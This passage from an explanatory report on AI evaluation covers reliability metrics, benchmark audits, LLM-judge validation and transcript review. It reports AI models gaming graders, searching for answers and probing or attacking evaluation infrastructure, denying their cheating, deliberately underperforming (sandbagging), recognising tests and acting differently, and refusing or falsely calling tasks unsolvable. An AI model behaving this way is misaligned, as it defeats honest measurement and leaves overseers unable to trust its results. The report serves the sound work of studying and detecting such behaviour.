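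By contrast, OpenAI itself found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol when it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI drew on everyday coding work while AISI studied a type of cyber exercise that had already caused problems. The newer model may misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often when it is assigned to attack something. No single propensity rate describes a model, so an institute should publish each rate with the scenario that produced it.

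### The case for measuring reliability separately

Researchers at Princeton University argue that average accuracy is a poor guide to an agent's reliability. For example, two agents could each score 70 per cent on 100 tasks, but one always succeeds on the same 70 and fails on the other 30, while the other has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding on every task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't predict which tasks the second will fail, and it has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding on the same task five times in a row.

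*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts and proposes twelve metrics for them. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, defined narrowly here, is how often the agent breaks the rules of the task and how bad the consequences are.

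Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The first agent above scores 1 and the second scores 0.16. The measure is closely related to NIST's split of the variance because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the within-item variance. In the worked example with a within-item variance of 0.11, consistency would be 0.56.

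The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its tasks that had been checked for errors. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with paraphrased instructions, altered formats and deliberately broken tools.

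Accuracy had risen a lot over the two years, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. Most models performed well when tools broke, but many had trouble when a request was reworded. Newer models' confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

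Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, has some of the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 20 per cent of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 5 per cent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that agent failures are commonly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones. A report should therefore list the worst cases alongside any average.

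In March 2026, the Princeton group asked NIST to build these ideas into its draft guidance on benchmarks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include worst-case outcomes and the spread of failures by severity.

The evidence is limited because the two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, each was run with only one scaffold, and a language model judged the violations. Using only five runs per task also makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task has a true consistency of zero, but with five runs the formula gives 0.2 on average. Consistency also partly depends on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always succeeds or always fails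 is bound to be consistent.

How much reliability matters to institutes depends on the danger. A model's unreliability does little to reduce the risk of a cyberattack, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Reliability matters much more for safeguards, which have to hold every time, and for agents that act without supervision. Measuring outcome consistency requires only repeated runs, which many testers already make, so there is little reason not to report it.

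### Which metrics an institute can rely on

The table sorts the metrics by what institutes can produce now. Some appear more than once because the same formula can be reliable for one claim but not for another.

| Metric | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | Routine | Software scores the answers, and more runs shrink the error |
| Success rate, pass@k and success on all k attempts, for short tasks | Routine | One set of cheap runs gives all three |
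| Attack success rate for a fixed set of known attacks | Routine | Testers can automate the attacks and repeat them on each new model |
| Outcome consistency | Routine | It needs only repeated runs of the same items |
| Accuracy on the wider class of questions | Feasible at high cost | It takes many varied items, and repeating a few items can't replace them |
| Success rate and steps completed in long attacks | Feasible at high cost | A run can take 15 hours and cost $168, and small differences between models take hundreds of runs to detect |
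| Time horizon within the range of the tasks | Feasible at high cost | Testers need human times for every task and large token budgets |
| Robustness to rewording and faults | Feasible at high cost | Every variation requires another set of runs |
| Upper bound on a rare behaviour in a stated scenario | Feasible at high cost | A bound of 1 per cent takes about 300 independent runs without the event |
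| Time horizon beyond the longest tasks | Not yet reliable | The figure is an extrapolation from a curve with few failures to fix it |
| Rate of unwanted behaviour as a forecast for ordinary use | Not yet reliable | The rate changes with the scenario and the instructions, and the model may recognise the simulation |
| Attack success rate as a forecast of resistance to new attacks | Not yet reliable | Known attacks are not a random sample of what attackers will invent |
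| Average severity of failures | Not yet reliable | The worst cases are too rare to measure, and the severity weights are a matter of judgement |

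## How benchmarks are validated

A score can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the benchmark's items and answer key are sound. Validation means checking them. The Network's July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguishes two kinds of validity. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. It has external validity if its results carry over from the test to real conditions. The EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to show external validity and reproducibility, as well as internal validity, which means that a result is not due to a fault in the test.

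### Does the benchmark measure the construct?

Once testers have defined the construct, they decide how a benchmark's items relate to it and record their reasons. The items may measure the construct directly, measure something related to it, or merely predict an outcome of interest.

The result is a written argument, which comparisons can support. Models that do well on the benchmark should also do well on others meant to measure the same ability. Security engineers who take the test should outscore beginners. If they don't, the items probably measure something other than security skill. But a plausible argument is easy to write, especially for testers who have already chosen a benchmark because it was available.

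### Do the items cover it?

Testers can list the kinds of task that the construct includes and count the items of each kind, although this won't reveal kinds missing from the list. SWE-bench Verified, which developers have widely used to report progress in coding, contains 500 software repairs, all from 12 open-source Python projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) notes that the reference repairs in its sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles other languages or large changes.

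### Are the answer keys right?

Each item in SWE-bench Verified is a problem that someone reported in a software project and the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. The repair counts as correct if it passes two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

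OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many faulty items. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500. Many faults remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 82 of these items (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

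In 49 of the 82 items, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One item's tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One item's description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

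OpenAI audited only items that a model was failing, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed items are 16 per cent of the 500. The 362 unaudited items may include more, particularly ones whose tests are too lenient, since models pass those and they would not have been selected for the audit.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 classed as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent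 audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable. Some of the gap probably arises because this audit's figure covers only unsolvable tasks, while a task can also be broken by being too easy to pass.

Strict tests and vague descriptions lower scores by causing good repairs to fail, while weak tests raise scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

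FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, contained many errors even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it for the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

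A developer and a research group made these audits, and both have a stake in the results. OpenAI sells models that the benchmarks rank. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. But both organisations reported faults in benchmarks they had built or recommended themselves, which makes the findings easier to believe.

Reviewers can also miss problems that a benchmark's authors missed. Epoch AI once judged the error rate in SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

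### Is the difficulty range useful?

An item that every model solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. Testers therefore run several models of different strength and calculate the success rate on each item. The question writers' difficulty ratings can be unreliable, as they were for GPQA-Diamond. The same runs can expose bad answer keys, because an item that strong models fail more often than weak ones is probably flawed.

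A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models, which can happen well below 100 per cent. At least 16 per cent of the items in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, so a model that had not memorised the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken the benchmark's limit for slowing progress in the models.

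### Have models seen the items in training?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test items or their answers. It can raise a score without any gain in ability. Outside testers usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's output.

OpenAI automated this search. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the description, the reference fix and the tests, then allowed it 15 turns to elicit the same details from another model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash). A judge model rated how much each target revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three targets could reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including the line numbers.

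A recitation like this is strong evidence that the model has seen the item, but failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from something it can't quote. The method also doesn't show how many points memory adds. OpenAI mentions 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved and that the company considered almost impossible. If memory explains all of them, it added about 6 percentage points, but the model may have guessed some of the answers.

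Keeping test items out of training data is more reliable than detecting them there later. Benchmark designers can keep items private, put a password on the files, or insert a canary string, a unique marker that lets model developers find the text and remove it from their training data. The marker only works if developers look for it. Private items can also leak if a developer logs them during a test.

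### Does the automatic grader agree with people?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to check an LLM judge against human grades on a representative sample. For example, experts could mark 200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge could mark the same answers without seeing the experts' grades.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
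|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Judge: incorrect | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

They agree on 174 answers, or 87 per cent. Some of this agreement would happen by luck. The judge accepts 45 per cent of the answers and the experts accept 40 per cent, so two graders who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 51 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for this:

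kappa = (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one grade is rare. If 190 of the 200 answers were incorrect, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the experts 95 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero. Having a second expert grade the same answers also helps in interpreting the judge's kappa. If the two experts reach a kappa of only 0.75 with each other, a judge at 0.73 performs about as well as a person.

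Kappa does not show what the judge's errors do to the reported score. This judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers (72 of 80) and 15 per cent of incorrect ones (18 of 120). On average, a model whose true score is p therefore gets:

reported score = 0.90 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p)

A weak model that answers 10 per cent of questions correctly gets a reported score of 22.5 per cent, and a strong one that answers 80 per cent correctly gets 75 per cent. The judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 70 percentage points to 52.5.

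Testers can use the formula in reverse to correct the judge's score. If the judge gives a new model 51 per cent on 2,000 answers, the corrected score is (0.51 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 48 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is wide, at about 41 to 55 per cent, because 200 human grades give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 49 to 53 per cent.

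All this assumes that the judge makes the same errors with the new model as with the old ones. Its errors may differ if, for instance, the new model writes longer and more confident answers, so the human-graded sample should include answers from every model in the comparison. The Network also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human grades to correct for a judge's average error on a much larger set.

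### Do scores predict anything outside the test?

To check external validity, testers need a second measurement closer to real use. METR examined whether code repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are good enough for the projects they were written for. It paid four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review passing repairs written by AI agents. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these repairs. They came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three account for 95 of its 500 items.

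The pass rate therefore overstates how much of an agent's work a project could use without changes. It may overstate the agent's ability by less, because maintainers can reject a working repair over its style, which an agent might fix if told to. METR also used only four reviewers, though it showed that its sample had pass rates like those of the full benchmark.

Testers can't stage a real attack, such as one on a hospital, to check whether a benchmark for dangerous abilities predicted it. Instead, they compare benchmark scores with results from an intermediate test, such as a simulated network or a laboratory task with volunteers. They then also need evidence linking those results to real attacks.

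### What the institutes have checked

Institutes have published less about their own benchmarks. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute examined 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests and found faults such as refusals and problems with tools. This checked how the tests ran, but an answer key can be wrong even when every run goes smoothly. No institute appears to have published an item-by-item audit on the scale of OpenAI's or Epoch's, though institutes may well do such audits in private, particularly for secret items about weapons.

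More is known about quality checks in Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for AISI's testing framework. AISI helped found the collection in 2024, and Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to the package page for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone who finds a faulty evaluation can report it and upload logs that show the problem.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* sets out the checks on a correction. The contributor writes software tests for any substantial change, tries the evaluation on a few items, and gives it a new version number if the change could affect results. A language model reviews the code, then a maintainer does. The maintainers also have routines in which an AI agent searches the whole collection for one kind of fault.

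These checks mostly show that the code implements a benchmark as its authors intended. The guide gives preference to evaluations with published results for at least one leading model, so that maintainers can check whether their version gives similar scores. But a faithful copy of SWE-bench Verified would reproduce both the scores and the 82 faulty items.

In September 2025, the collection's maintainers asked users for feedback and got detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection at the time, reports that users did not fully trust the evaluations and duplicated work by doing their own checks. Some evaluations crashed, some had poor data, and others failed silently because of badly configured tools or unnoticed cheating. Arcadia Impact had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time workers for more than 90 evaluations.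 It was asking for $50,000 and had reason to stress the problems, but it also printed warm praise from AISI staff.

The collection has since grown to more than 200 evaluations. It no longer accepts code for new ones, so authors keep their own code and list it in a register. The maintainers have also stopped enforcing their earlier code-quality standards, so an institute that picks an evaluation from the register will probably have to do more of the checking itself.

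### NIST's tests on withheld data

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. The programme is designed to prevent contamination by testing models on data that developers have never had. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, and the first tests cover useful skills rather than dangerous ones.

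NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part in the programme. Specialists can provide a dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it. Developers can submit a model, which NIST runs on the available tests in order of arrival. NIST then publishes the model's name and its scores, with their uncertainty, on a public leaderboard. Participation is voluntary, and the programme will grow in four phases, the first of which admits very few outside models and tests.

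The table combines the three opening tasks from NIST's *AITE Overview* with the first scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. All the scores are for one unnamed example model, and lower is better in every row.

| Domain | Task | Trials | First score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons) | Judge from part of a chart whether it shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 |
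| Human genome | Judge from an image whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 |
| Public safety | Judge from three video frames whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 (a weighted sum of two error rates) |

The genome score averages the rate at which the model accepts lists that contain mistakes and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would score 0.50. The example model did worse, and with an interval of 0.55 to 0.57, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The model may systematically misread these images, or the prompts or labels may be faulty.

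Outsiders can't tell whether the labels are correct because they can't see the items. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification* (2026) says that the labels come from a highly accurate genome assembly that experts confirmed. Earlier work had validated the approach, and an expert spot-checked this dataset. That may be enough, but experts also vetted FrontierMath, and two in five of its problems turned out to need corrections.

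Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI and an independent auditor could both audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. According to NIST's *FAQs*, AITE treats the data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. NIST could still allow some scrutiny by publishing a few sample items, as Epoch does with 12 FrontierMath problems, or by letting outside experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It could also release each dataset after retiring it. For now, NIST warns readers not to expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

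### Objections to NIST's draft guidance

A benchmark can pass every check and still leave out the harms that matter to the people a model affects. In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups raised this objection to NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* argued that the draft gives too little help with testing for discrimination.

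NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when testers define what to measure. The groups want testers of systems used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently and whether its results disadvantage a protected group more than others. They also want NIST and CAISI to help pay for benchmarks in these fields, because existing ones were not built to detect such patterns.

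Other objections came from the trial. Automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates that people found by reading the raw data, so the groups want human review and field tests alongside benchmarks. NFHA also found that a test can stop working when a company withdraws the model used as the judge. In the letter, the groups ask for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, which they think the draft lacks.

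The draft is meant for testers with any purpose, so NIST could reasonably leave rules on discrimination to guidance for particular fields. That would not address the groups' point that evaluations shape what developers build and that testers tend to measure what the guidance mentions. The two sides are closer on human review, since NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so readers will probably have to infer any response from the changes in the final version.

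## Checking transcripts for cheating and for models that recognise a test

Testers have to read the transcripts because a score doesn't show how an agent succeeded or why it failed. An agent that finds the hidden flag in a cyber task may have broken into the target, or it may have found the flag in a blog post about the same puzzle. Failure may reflect a lack of skill, but the agent may also have refused, misread the instructions or tried to use a tool that wasn't installed.

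*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores were too high or too low. A scoring bug made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent on one set of tasks. On another benchmark, an overly strict grader lowered the score of Opus 4.5 by 17 per cent. In the paper's own study of airline customer service, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50 per cent in how often leading agents could succeed on all five attempts.

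AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers the 6,390 cyber transcripts that the institute examined in 2025, from agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30 per cent. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, and declared the task unsolvable with the information provided in about 30 per cent of their messages. A low pass rate for such an agent partly reflects its caution or lack of persistence.

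### Seven steps from a question to a result

Some of those transcripts were as long as a novel, so people can read only a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extend human reading with scanners, programs that search transcripts for a pattern. A scanner may look for fixed phrases or use an LLM judge. The researchers, who came from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. CAISI advised on the tool's features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

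Their running example begins with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

1. Testers decide what they want to learn from the transcripts. Here, they wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended. They also record the set-up, such as the token limit and what the agents had been told.

2. They put the transcripts in a searchable database and remove incomplete runs.

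3. They read some by hand. A random sample can miss the odd cases, so they also pick out suspiciously short successes, runs that hit a limit, and easy tasks failed by a model that solved harder ones. In the example, some agents had called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording.

4. They turn the general question into one about visible signs. "Did the evaluation work?" became "Did agents fail because they refused?", with both open refusals and evasive behaviour counting as signs.

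5. They write the scanner. An LLM judge read each whole transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial, indirect or critical. It had to read to the end because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Early versions sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the testers made the instructions clearer.

6. They compare the scanner's labels with human ones. The sample has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will discover what it misses.

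7. They use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that a model refused.

On 400 human-labelled samples, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals, where 1 would mean it found every refusal and raised no false alarms. It chose the right one of the four labels 99 per cent of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but then gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved this.

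These figures probably overstate how well scanners work in general. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels. While checking the labels, the researchers noticed that some agents avoided a task by claiming it was impossible. They added this to the definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a stricter test, for the same reason that testers hold back some benchmark items when they tune a prompt. Dubois and colleagues don't know how many labels are enough, or how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

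### A corrected score

Suppose a model makes 400 runs on a cyber benchmark and the software records 200 successes, or 50 per cent. A scanner flags 30 of the successes as possible cheating. Testers read all 30 and confirm 18. They also read a random 50 of the 170 successes that the scanner did not flag and find one more cheat, which suggests about 3.4 among the 170. If the estimated 21.4 cheats count as failures, the score falls:

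(200 − 21.4) / 400 = 44.7 per cent

If a sample of 50 contains one cheat, the 170 could contain anywhere from 1 to about 15. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 42 to 45 per cent, before allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

The failures need checking too. Suppose the model refused in 25 of them and met a broken tool in another 15. These 40 runs reveal little about its ability, so the testers might leave them out:

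178.6 / 360 = 49.6 per cent

This is close to the original score only because the errors happened to cancel out. Another model that also scored 50 per cent might have cheated more and refused less, and its corrected score would then be much lower.

Leaving runs out is safe only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly refused the hardest tasks. It would be better to repair the tool and repeat the runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. In the example, discarding the cheated runs would raise the score to 52.7 per cent, which is too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

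### CAISI's search of its own records

In late 2025, CAISI searched its past transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers built it, regardless of the model's intentions. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

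| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Share of all runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Consulted later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a known software flaw) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

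The rates are lower bounds. The first three are too small to change most conclusions, but the last one could. If a model had a recorded success rate of 20 per cent on CVE-Bench and cheated at this average rate, about a quarter of its successes would be false.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the scanner, in which three LLM judges each received the transcript, the recorded score, the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. The judges rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if their average rating was at least 5. Before CAISI supplied the intended solutions, the judges often raised false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where flags can be hidden in many ways. CAISI started with judges that flagged too many cases because a person can dismiss false alarms but would not see cases the judges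 missed.

The search also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. Nobody had told the models not to look up Cybench answers, so some of the cheating broke no stated rule. The CVE-Bench rules were too strict. They banned looking up any additional information, including the target's source code, which CAISI considered reasonable to download. CAISI rewrote the rules, which also reduced false alarms. It now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

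CAISI read other testers' published transcripts and found that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. CAISI's scores were therefore not directly comparable with theirs. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which set-up to use.

### AISI's study of five models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, measures how often models try to cheat, whether or not they succeed. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises with a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An LLM judge searched the finished runs for out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts. The researchers revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases they had identified by hand. The judge may still have missed some attempts, so these rates are also lower bounds.

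All five models tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each based on 475 runs. The intervals in the table are calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10–16% |
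| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 6–11% |

GPT-5.4 probably tried to cheat more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but the differences between neighbouring models in the table could be due to chance. The true intervals may also be wider, because 475 would fit five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in AISI's cyber suite, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

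These rates can't be compared with CAISI's, which count only cheating that produced a recorded success. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results, though it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one misconfigured task that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI described this case four days before the more serious incident of 25 July began, so it already had some warning about what agents with internet access might do.

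More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. CAISI's *Background* cites research from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that found generally higher cheating rates in more capable models. But that research used deliberately impossible tasks, so cheating was the only way to score. Five models from two companies are also too few to settle the question.

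When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Constantin wrote that most models would not admit doing anything wrong, which suggests more concealment than AISI's wording does. Models often acknowledged an action but said it was allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to cheating either. It often did not discuss the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Testers therefore need to check a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to theirs.

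### Transect and very long runs

On 7 October 2026, AISI released Transect, a free tool, built on Inspect Scout, that helps people follow runs too long to read in full. Testers define the kinds of activity they expect in a task. LLM judges then divide the run into phases and label them. Transect puts the labels on a timeline with the tokens used, the work delegated to other agents, and events such as messages from a human operator. Each label links to the part of the transcript it came from, so a reviewer can check it.

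*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning research paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in work delegated to sub-agents. The timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Someone grading only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

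Testers can use several judges in Transect and see how far the judges agree. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, and that checking this still requires a comparison with human experts. They demonstrated the tool on only one run and did not measure how accurate its labels are across many runs.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or reasoning, or the model's behaviour may change without a stated reason.

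Testers can measure stated awareness if they can see the model's reasoning. Dubois and colleagues supply a scanner that labels each transcript "yes", "no" or "unsure". It also records which details made the model suspicious, what it thought the test was for, and whether it mentioned its suspicion only in its reasoning. These details can help testers make the environment more convincing. For example, researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues also suggest comparing the rate of stated awareness in tests with the rate in real use, since a model may sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one.

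Even a model's explicit statements about whether it is being tested can be hard to interpret. iTnews reports that in AISI's July incident, a Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but still seems to have treated its developers as part of the exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree when tested* reports that AISI could not say whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

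Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Scanners work on recorded words and actions. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that follows the seven-step method to check whether a model's reasoning fits its answer, and the paper explicitly rules out claims about the model's internal processes. Testers can compare how a model behaves in an obvious test and in a more natural version, but any difference may come from something else that changed between the two.

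This is a serious problem for propensity tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of runs, testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

Suppose it mentions its suspicion in half of the runs it recognises. The testers can discard those, but the rate in the remaining runs is still only 4 per cent:

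(0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 1) / 0.6 = 4

The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks everyone around it is simulated may do things it would not do to real people. Testers can't tell the size or even the direction of the error unless they know how often the model silently recognises a test.

Test recognition affects capability tests less, because they measure the model's best performance and a model that recognises the test will usually still try. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because too high a score would be penalised, and another in which it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Sandbagging can only hide an ability, so success without cheating is still good evidence of what a model can do, even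 if the model recognised the test.

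## Simulated networks for testing cyberattack capability

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, are probably the most developed tests that any institute runs. AISI has described how it builds them and has published results for several generations of models, so readers can trace a range from its design to the news coverage of its results.

### How a range differs from a single challenge

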